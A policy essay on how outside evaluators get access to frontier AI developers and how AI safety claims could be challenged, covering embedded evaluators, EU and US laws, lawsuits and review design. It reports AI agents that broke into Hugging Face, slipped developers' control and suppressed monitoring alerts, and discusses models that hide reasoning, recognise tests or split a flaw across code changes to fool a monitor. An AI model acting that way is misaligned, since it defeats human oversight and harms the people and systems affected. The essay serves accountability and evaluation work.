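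METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Reuters, a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and editing the report, they had kept in mind the risk that it might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

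On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily inside a developer. They would have the kind of access employees have and could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

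The companies' fear has some basis. METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR already shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

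### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the placement of six METR evaluators inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

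The architecture is the most troublesome exception, because it can affect safety directly. If a developer redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in words, its chain of thought would reveal less about its intentions. An evaluator who did not know about the redesign might trust the written reasoning too much. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, though Anthropic itself decides when they do.

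METR has the right to publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's two 2026 reviews of the Opus 4.6 risk arguments, so the new terms are a large improvement. METR has yet to use the new right on a major report. Between the announcement and late November, it published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing it presented as the embedded team's own report.

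Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The approval requirement lets Anthropic block a whole report. There are good reasons to control what an evaluator publishes about such weapons, but redaction would be enough to remove the dangerous details. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

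When Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty in September, it promised access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and talking to staff, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Faculty's tasks include attacking the models as a malicious user might, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. But by October, Anthropic was saying that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It wants newer evaluators to show first that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

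### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The company said that assessors would get some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms, which thezvi quotes at length. They differ from METR's at Anthropic on almost every point:

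| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records |
| Conversations | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI selects the staff |
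| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with a special rule for what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. These grounds are broader than Anthropic's list of exceptions, since a developer could describe almost any detail of its training methods as intellectual property.

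METR's agreement with OpenAI covers much less than its placement at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample outputs from saved versions of the model, and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

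Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Finding faults for the developer to fix is useful but gives the public little independent evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

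The terms reported so far don't require either company to let an evaluator finish an assessment, or to announce that it has ended one early. Publicity provides some protection. Apollo is known to owe two reports, so their absence would be noticeable, unlike a company's silent departure from METR's four-company exercise.

### Four claims about subversion

OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases for models during training and internal use. Apollo will test four claims that such a safety case could rely on:

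1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record without any known attempts means little if nobody could have noticed one. As an invented example, suppose a trustworthy model has a 98% chance of getting through months of internal use without a confirmed alarm. If monitors can detect subversive reasoning, a subversive model might have only a 15% chance of doing the same, and the Kemeny–Oppenheim weight of a clean record is (0.98 − 0.15) / (0.98 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If the subversive model can hide its reasoning, its chance might be 85%, and the weight falls to (0.98 − 0.85) / (0.98 + 0.85), or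 about 0.07.

The second claim has a similar weakness if the model can recognise a test. Apollo may be most likely to find something new by investigating the first claim. Records of what OpenAI rewarded during training are less likely to mislead an investigator than the model's behaviour is, provided Apollo sees the relevant records. Its first report will cover these training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims.

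Six people working full-time for four months would put in 24 person-months, about six times what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument put in. They will also see material those reviewers had to reconstruct or do without. But the reported terms don't require OpenAI to stop training, or even to reply, if Apollo rejects one of the four claims. Transluce may learn more about how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions, because the two plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include this information.

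### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. Apollo can publish this if it finds the reward in the training records. If OpenAI has not supplied those records, Apollo needs an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

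The rule has some merit, because the engineer may be wrong and a formal statement from the company is stronger evidence than one person's memory. The bigger problem is that OpenAI also selects the people Apollo talks to. Suppose 100 people worked on the training run and five have serious doubts about it. Even if OpenAI picked ten of the 100 at random, there would be a 58% chance that it picked none of the five. Evaluators need to be able to ask an employee who else is worried and then talk to those people. When Philip Rittenhouse named 28 Oak Ridge colleagues who shared his concerns about emergency cooling, anyone in the hearing room could note the names. An Apollo assessor who heard such a list would need OpenAI's agreement to interview the people on it.

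Employees also have to feel safe talking. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, the subject of Apollo's fourth claim.

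Balesni gave a similar account of his dismissal. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang did not say her own contacts had led to her dismissal, but she thought remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

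OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

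The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged misconduct in enough detail for anyone to judge it, and it may have legal reasons not to. The three people it dismissed have an obvious interest in defending their own version. But the dismissals could damage the evaluations even if OpenAI had good grounds, because an engineer who reads both accounts still cannot tell which conversations with METR could lead to dismissal. Anthropic's staff have a clearer rule, which is to treat METR as a colleague except on the listed subjects. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and the evaluators asked for protection from retaliation in their open letter.

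### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

All three former employees see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside assessors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already committed the company publicly, and says nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluator's team.

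thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but points out that they have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

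OpenAI called this a first phase and said that more embedded engagements would follow in the longer term. It also said that it had designed the procedures with the assessors' input and that there were no agreed standards yet for such work. These are reasonable arguments for starting small, but the assessors still have less access than an employee, who does not normally need the company's permission to talk to each colleague or lose access to a project after six weeks. OpenAI has therefore not yet kept the pledge, though it still could.

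### Levels of access

Companies can call very different arrangements "deep access", so it helps to break access into parts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with black-box access can only prompt a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

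The taxonomy combines these into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for a step change in capabilities.

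The autumn arrangements don't each fit neatly into one level. All those with a known length last more than 20 business days, the taxonomy's longest category, whereas in 2025 Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's information at Anthropic comes closest to AL3, apart from the architecture, while Apollo and Transluce get the substantial but selected information of AL2. The order is different for access to the model itself. Goodfire needs grey-box or white-box access because its work requires seeing inside OpenAI's models, while METR will sample outputs at OpenAI, which requires only black-box access.

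Of the evaluators at OpenAI, Goodfire probably has the deepest view of a model and the least independent role, so a high access level is weak evidence of how freely an evaluator can challenge the company. The access taxonomy doesn't cover who chooses the questions, who may speak to staff or who controls publication. It was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where these factors matter less than in an investigation of a company's conduct.

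More access can also make it harder to give evaluators evidence without revealing company secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees next-word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and some of its architecture. A company that wants to hide its architecture completely might also have to withhold useful research tools. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of which files people open, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

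### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whereas six people at a frontier AI company would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

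A larger team would help but would not be enough. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a group of complex trades, although its main federal regulator had around 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the regulator had missed warnings in the reports it did receive.

The difference in legal powers is more important. Federal examiners in the United States can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and could not insist on staying if Anthropic asked it to leave. If it found that a training run was dangerous, it could tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but it could not stop the run.

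METR is freer than a bank examiner to publish its findings, because examiners' reports are normally confidential. A regulator can work in private if it has the power to make a bank change its conduct. An evaluator without that power depends on other people learning what it found, so limits on publication weaken it much more.

People who work inside a company for years may also adopt its outlook. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners as too deferential to the banks. Bank regulators move examiners between banks partly to prevent this.

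Critics suspect that METR shared Anthropic's outlook before its staff began working inside the company. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others doubt METR's independence from Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR's staff can believe that AI could be catastrophic without believing that Anthropic handles it well, and their reviews have criticised the company's evidence in detail. But sharing an office with Anthropic's risk assessors every day could make the assessors' assumptions seem more natural to METR's embedded team of six. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also shuts out the colleagues best placed to notice if the team began to think like Anthropic's own staff.

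## Does any law let outsiders contest an AI safety claim?

None of the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States lets an outsider contest a developer's safety claim before release, the way an intervenor can contest a reactor licence. The EU has a panel of experts who can warn its regulator about a dangerous model, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Otherwise, outsiders need the developer's consent or have to go to court, usually after something has gone wrong.

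| | Who may challenge | What they may see | Must the developer answer? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Experts chosen by the European Commission | Public material, and documents the Commission agrees to demand | It must answer the Commission, but not the experts | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators the developer appoints | The model, and information needed to test it | It must pass on their available reports | The developer, though the Commission can step in |
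| Illinois audit law | An auditor the developer hires | All material reasonably needed for the audit | It must publish the audit report, with redactions | The attorney general can seek a penalty in court |
| California's SB 813 | A state-approved verifier, if the developer hires one | Whatever the two agree | No | The developer |
| A lawsuit | The state, or someone with legal standing | Documents the other side has to disclose | Yes | A court |

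### Europe's expert panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created a scientific panel to advise the Commission, the EU's executive. Its members must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Like an intervenor's contention, the alert must set out facts and reasons. But the Commission can decline to pursue an alert, whereas a licensing board must rule on any contention it admits.

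An alert also suits objections about a concrete risk better than objections about missing evidence. The reviewers of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's arguments mostly found gaps in the evidence, which do not clearly point to a concrete risk. A panel that found the same gaps might have no grounds for an alert, whereas in a reactor hearing such a gap can be grounds for an objection.

The Commission's own powers are much stronger, and it has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. It may evaluate a model to check whether the developer has complied with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. Investigating systemic risks lets evaluators test whether the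 developer's safety claim is true. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This procedure does not require a developer to delay a release while the panel reads the safety argument. Article 89 also lets companies that build products on a model complain that its developer has broken the Act, but it does not give researchers or the public that right.

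### Europe's Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially, but they can do this themselves. The Commission published the Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply. Those who sign its safety chapter also promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that may pose systemic risks, but Meta declined to sign.

The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one that has already had a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

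The second exception could matter considerably because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that offered low pay and strict publication terms might find no evaluator willing to do the work, and it would still decide for itself whether to release the model. The Code also provides for outsiders to evaluate the model, not to challenge the developer's written argument, so an evaluator could run every test competently without asking whether the tests support the conclusion.

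### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification (DLA Piper, 2026).

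The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with that part of the act. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient. The experiment in Gujarat removed this incentive.

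The audit mainly checks compliance. Suppose a developer's framework promises a survey of 16 employees before each release, and treats a model as safe if most of them think it is unlikely to replace a researcher. The developer could pass the audit by running the survey as promised, even if the survey was weak evidence. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but sets no standard for how good the tests must be.

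Auditors may be able to go further because the part of the act they audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a developer had counted an employee's missing answer as a "no" could ask whether the published summary misled readers. However, the ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest developer with a poor argument would probably pass.

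The developer has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The act guarantees state officials access only to a redacted copy. The developer does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations. If it breaks the rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives nobody the power to stop a release, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. Citizens can report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a flaw in a safety argument does not count as one, and officials may choose not to review citizens' reports.

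### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These organizations must show that they can assess an AI system's risks, so they could in principle test a safety argument as well as compliance. The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

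A developer may hire a verifier mainly to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case, so the plaintiff's lawyers would have good reason to look for faults in the audit. Without a lawsuit, the public may learn little, because the annual reports that verifiers must give the state describe their methods and funding, not what they found about particular models.

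A companion law regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register that the state must open by 1 January 2029, after which auditors must be registered to sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The law will let the public report an auditor's misconduct, but not contest the safety claim the auditor examined.

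### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have licensed verifiers assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50. In the survey example, a verifier could fail the developer because the survey was poor evidence, even if the developer had run it exactly as promised.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of verification, welcomes the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable, which would give verifiers some reason to be accurate. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier.

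Other outsiders would have little time to object. One sponsor's office says developers would have to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time they deploy it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Illinois act sets the same deadline. A critic might therefore first read the safety claim on the day the model comes out.

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the shape of Congress's work on AI as still unclear. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, somebody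 will have to reintroduce it. If passed, it would override state rules on auditing AI developers, so Illinois's audits might never begin.

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed requiring independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards, and developers would have to give them the access they needed.

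### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an assessment could include a serious attempt to defeat the controls, or only a check that they exist.

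The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit. When a developer skips an audit under the accord, the government can complain but cannot penalize it. A state might still argue that the company misled the public by making a promise it did not keep, much as California is now arguing about OpenAI's other statements on safety.

### Challenging safety claims in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because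 OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

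A lawsuit gives a challenger powers that METR and Apollo lack. The state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, including people OpenAI might not have picked for an interview. But the state has to prove its case, whereas a reactor's owner has to prove that the reactor is safe. The penalties may also be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

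Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If developers expect candid reports to be used as evidence against them, they may publish less unless the law requires publication.

Two other cases come closer to stopping a model in advance. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as a basis for standing in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, so the nonprofits may have standing too. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt a large part of an industry, which is much harder than showing that one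 safety argument has a gap.

In the other case, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the request was still pending. If the judge granted it, OpenAI would have to undergo outside review, but a remedy in one lawsuit would not give other outsiders a right to take part.

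### Protection for employees and researchers

The Illinois act forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, though LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that a change to the state's general whistleblower law also protects good-faith reports of violations. The act protects reports to state officials, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

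Outside evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed say the company objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, but a rule like the one in Illinois would not clearly have protected those conversations. California's 2025 frontier AI law has a similar list. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, also protect contractors. They protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

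In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions discouraged outside researchers from testing AI models. They asked developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing their findings.

The EU's Code of Practice later adopted much of this idea. Its signatories promise some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators do not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse private data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But developers choose who gets this access, so a researcher who finds a flaw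 through an ordinary account may still have to rely on the company's goodwill.

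## How could challenge of an AI safety case be designed and staffed?

No frontier AI law gives outsiders a procedure for contesting a safety case before release. Anyone who wants to create one has to decide how many teams to use, who should be on them, when they start, what power they have and who settles disputes.

### One team or two?

Clymer and colleagues, who proposed reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, want a third party to write the risk cases. The two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person, much as opposing sides do before an FDA committee. Experts would put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and regulators could fund red teams to make this possible.

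Matching a developer's effort would take a lot of staff time. If thirty employees spent two months on a safety case, challengers would need 60 person-months to match them, or 15 times what the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case spent. Equal effort may also be unnecessary, since a counter-case needs only one strong defeater.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a single lead auditor who brings in specialists and takes responsibility for the whole result. A lead auditor could not assume that someone else had done the work, as each organisation could with the Nimrod. But a lead auditor's blind spot could affect the entire review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could inspect audits by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. One affordable compromise would be to use one team for every case and a second for the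 most dangerous models and a few others chosen at random.

### Sincere critics or assigned ones?

Nemeth's experiments support using critics who really doubt the claim. But a regulator can't count on finding qualified doubters for every safety case, and a team made up only of doubters may reach a predetermined conclusion, as Team B did.

The two approaches can be combined. The regulator could assign every reviewer to look for flaws and then privately ask each one how likely the main claim is to be true. The reviewers with the most doubts would write the counter-case, and a reviewer who found the safety case convincing would check that the counter-case was fair.

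### During training or before release?

An early review examines a model that may still change a great deal, while a review just before release examines the system people will use. But by then the developer has announced a date and has much more to lose from an objection. It may also have been using the model internally for months.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting training runs, releases and serious incidents each trigger a review. Early access is becoming more important because tests of finished models are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Records of what the developer rewarded during training do not have this weakness.

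During training, reviewers could examine the developer's plan, including which test results would count as failure. They could then examine the results before release. If the developer has to commit to a definition of failure early, it can't choose a more convenient one later.

### Advice or the power to stop?

Developers may speak more openly to an adviser than to somebody who can block a product, but advisers are easy to overrule. The FDA overruled its own advisers when it approved aducanumab. A company can't ignore reviewers who have the power to stop a release, but a mistaken objection might then delay a product by months, and the reviewers would need legal authority that no AI evaluator has.

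A middle option is to let reviewers delay a release. The developer could not release the model until it had answered every serious objection in writing and a named executive had signed the decision. It could still go ahead against the reviewers' advice, but it would have to give reasons that a court or journalist could examine later.

Even this requires knowing who makes the decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so actual practice may be better or worse. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

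### Who settles disputes?

A developer that judges the objections itself can dismiss good ones, while challengers given that role can refuse to accept any answer. In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, an evaluator such as a regulator or an industry committee decides after hearing both sides. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements about access, findings and redactions, designed not to delay the rest of the audit.

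A separate panel would let the challengers argue as hard as they like, because someone else would be responsible for fairness. But the panel would need some of the same scarce experts. It could take up less of their time by hearing only the disputes that remain after a written exchange, as a licensing board hears only the contentions it has admitted.

### One review from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer wants its new model to write software inside the company. A second AI model, the monitor, reads each code change. The safety case claims that the monitor would catch any attempt by the coding model to hide a dangerous flaw, because it caught 198 of 200 test attacks. A regulator assigns six reviewers to challenge the claim and three other people to a panel that will settle disputes.

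The developer first has to state which model, monitor and tools the claim covers, which teams will use them and for how long, what counts as serious harm, and what decision the safety case supports. The panel approves this scope, but reviewers can ask to widen it, because the developer could otherwise leave out the most dangerous use.

Before reading the argument, each reviewer spends a day alone writing down how such a system could cause harm. Each then reads the safety case, names its weakest step and estimates the chance that the main claim is false. The panel opens these opinions only after all six have arrived. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this order, which also gives the team a list of early objections to review at the end.

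After the envelopes are opened, the reviewers can use a checklist to look for anything they all missed. Using it earlier might narrow their search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters from real safety cases into seven broad categories that could serve as the checklist.

The reviewers then ask for the 200 test attacks, the monitor's instructions and interviews with the engineers who built the monitor. The developer refuses to send out the instructions because they would help an attacker. The panel lets two reviewers read them on the developer's premises.

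The reviewers find that every test attack was contained in a single change to the code. They write a counter-case arguing that the coding model could spread a flaw over five changes that each look harmless, and that the monitor would miss the flaw because it reads one change at a time. They add that the monitor is an earlier version of the coding model and may share its blind spots.

The developer has to answer each point in writing. It tries 50 attacks, each split over several changes, and the monitor catches only 31. The developer then has the monitor read a week's changes together, and it catches 46 of the 50.

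In the second round, the reviewers examine the new tests and point out that four of the 50 attacks still succeeded and that none targeted the monitor's own code. The developer agrees that people should approve every change to that code, but the two sides still disagree about whether 46 out of 50 is good enough.

The panel rules that the evidence supports the claim that the monitor would probably catch an attempt to hide a flaw in ordinary product code, but not the original claim about "any attempt". It recommends allowing the coding model to work on ordinary product code, provided that the company shuts the model off after the first confirmed attempt. A model that could keep trying would eventually get past a monitor that misses 8% of attacks, but this condition would usually limit it to one try.

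An executive then makes the decision and signs the reasons. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that safety documents written with AI can look coherent even if nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to state what they do not understand. For example, the panel could ask the executive what would happen if the monitor failed for an hour. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

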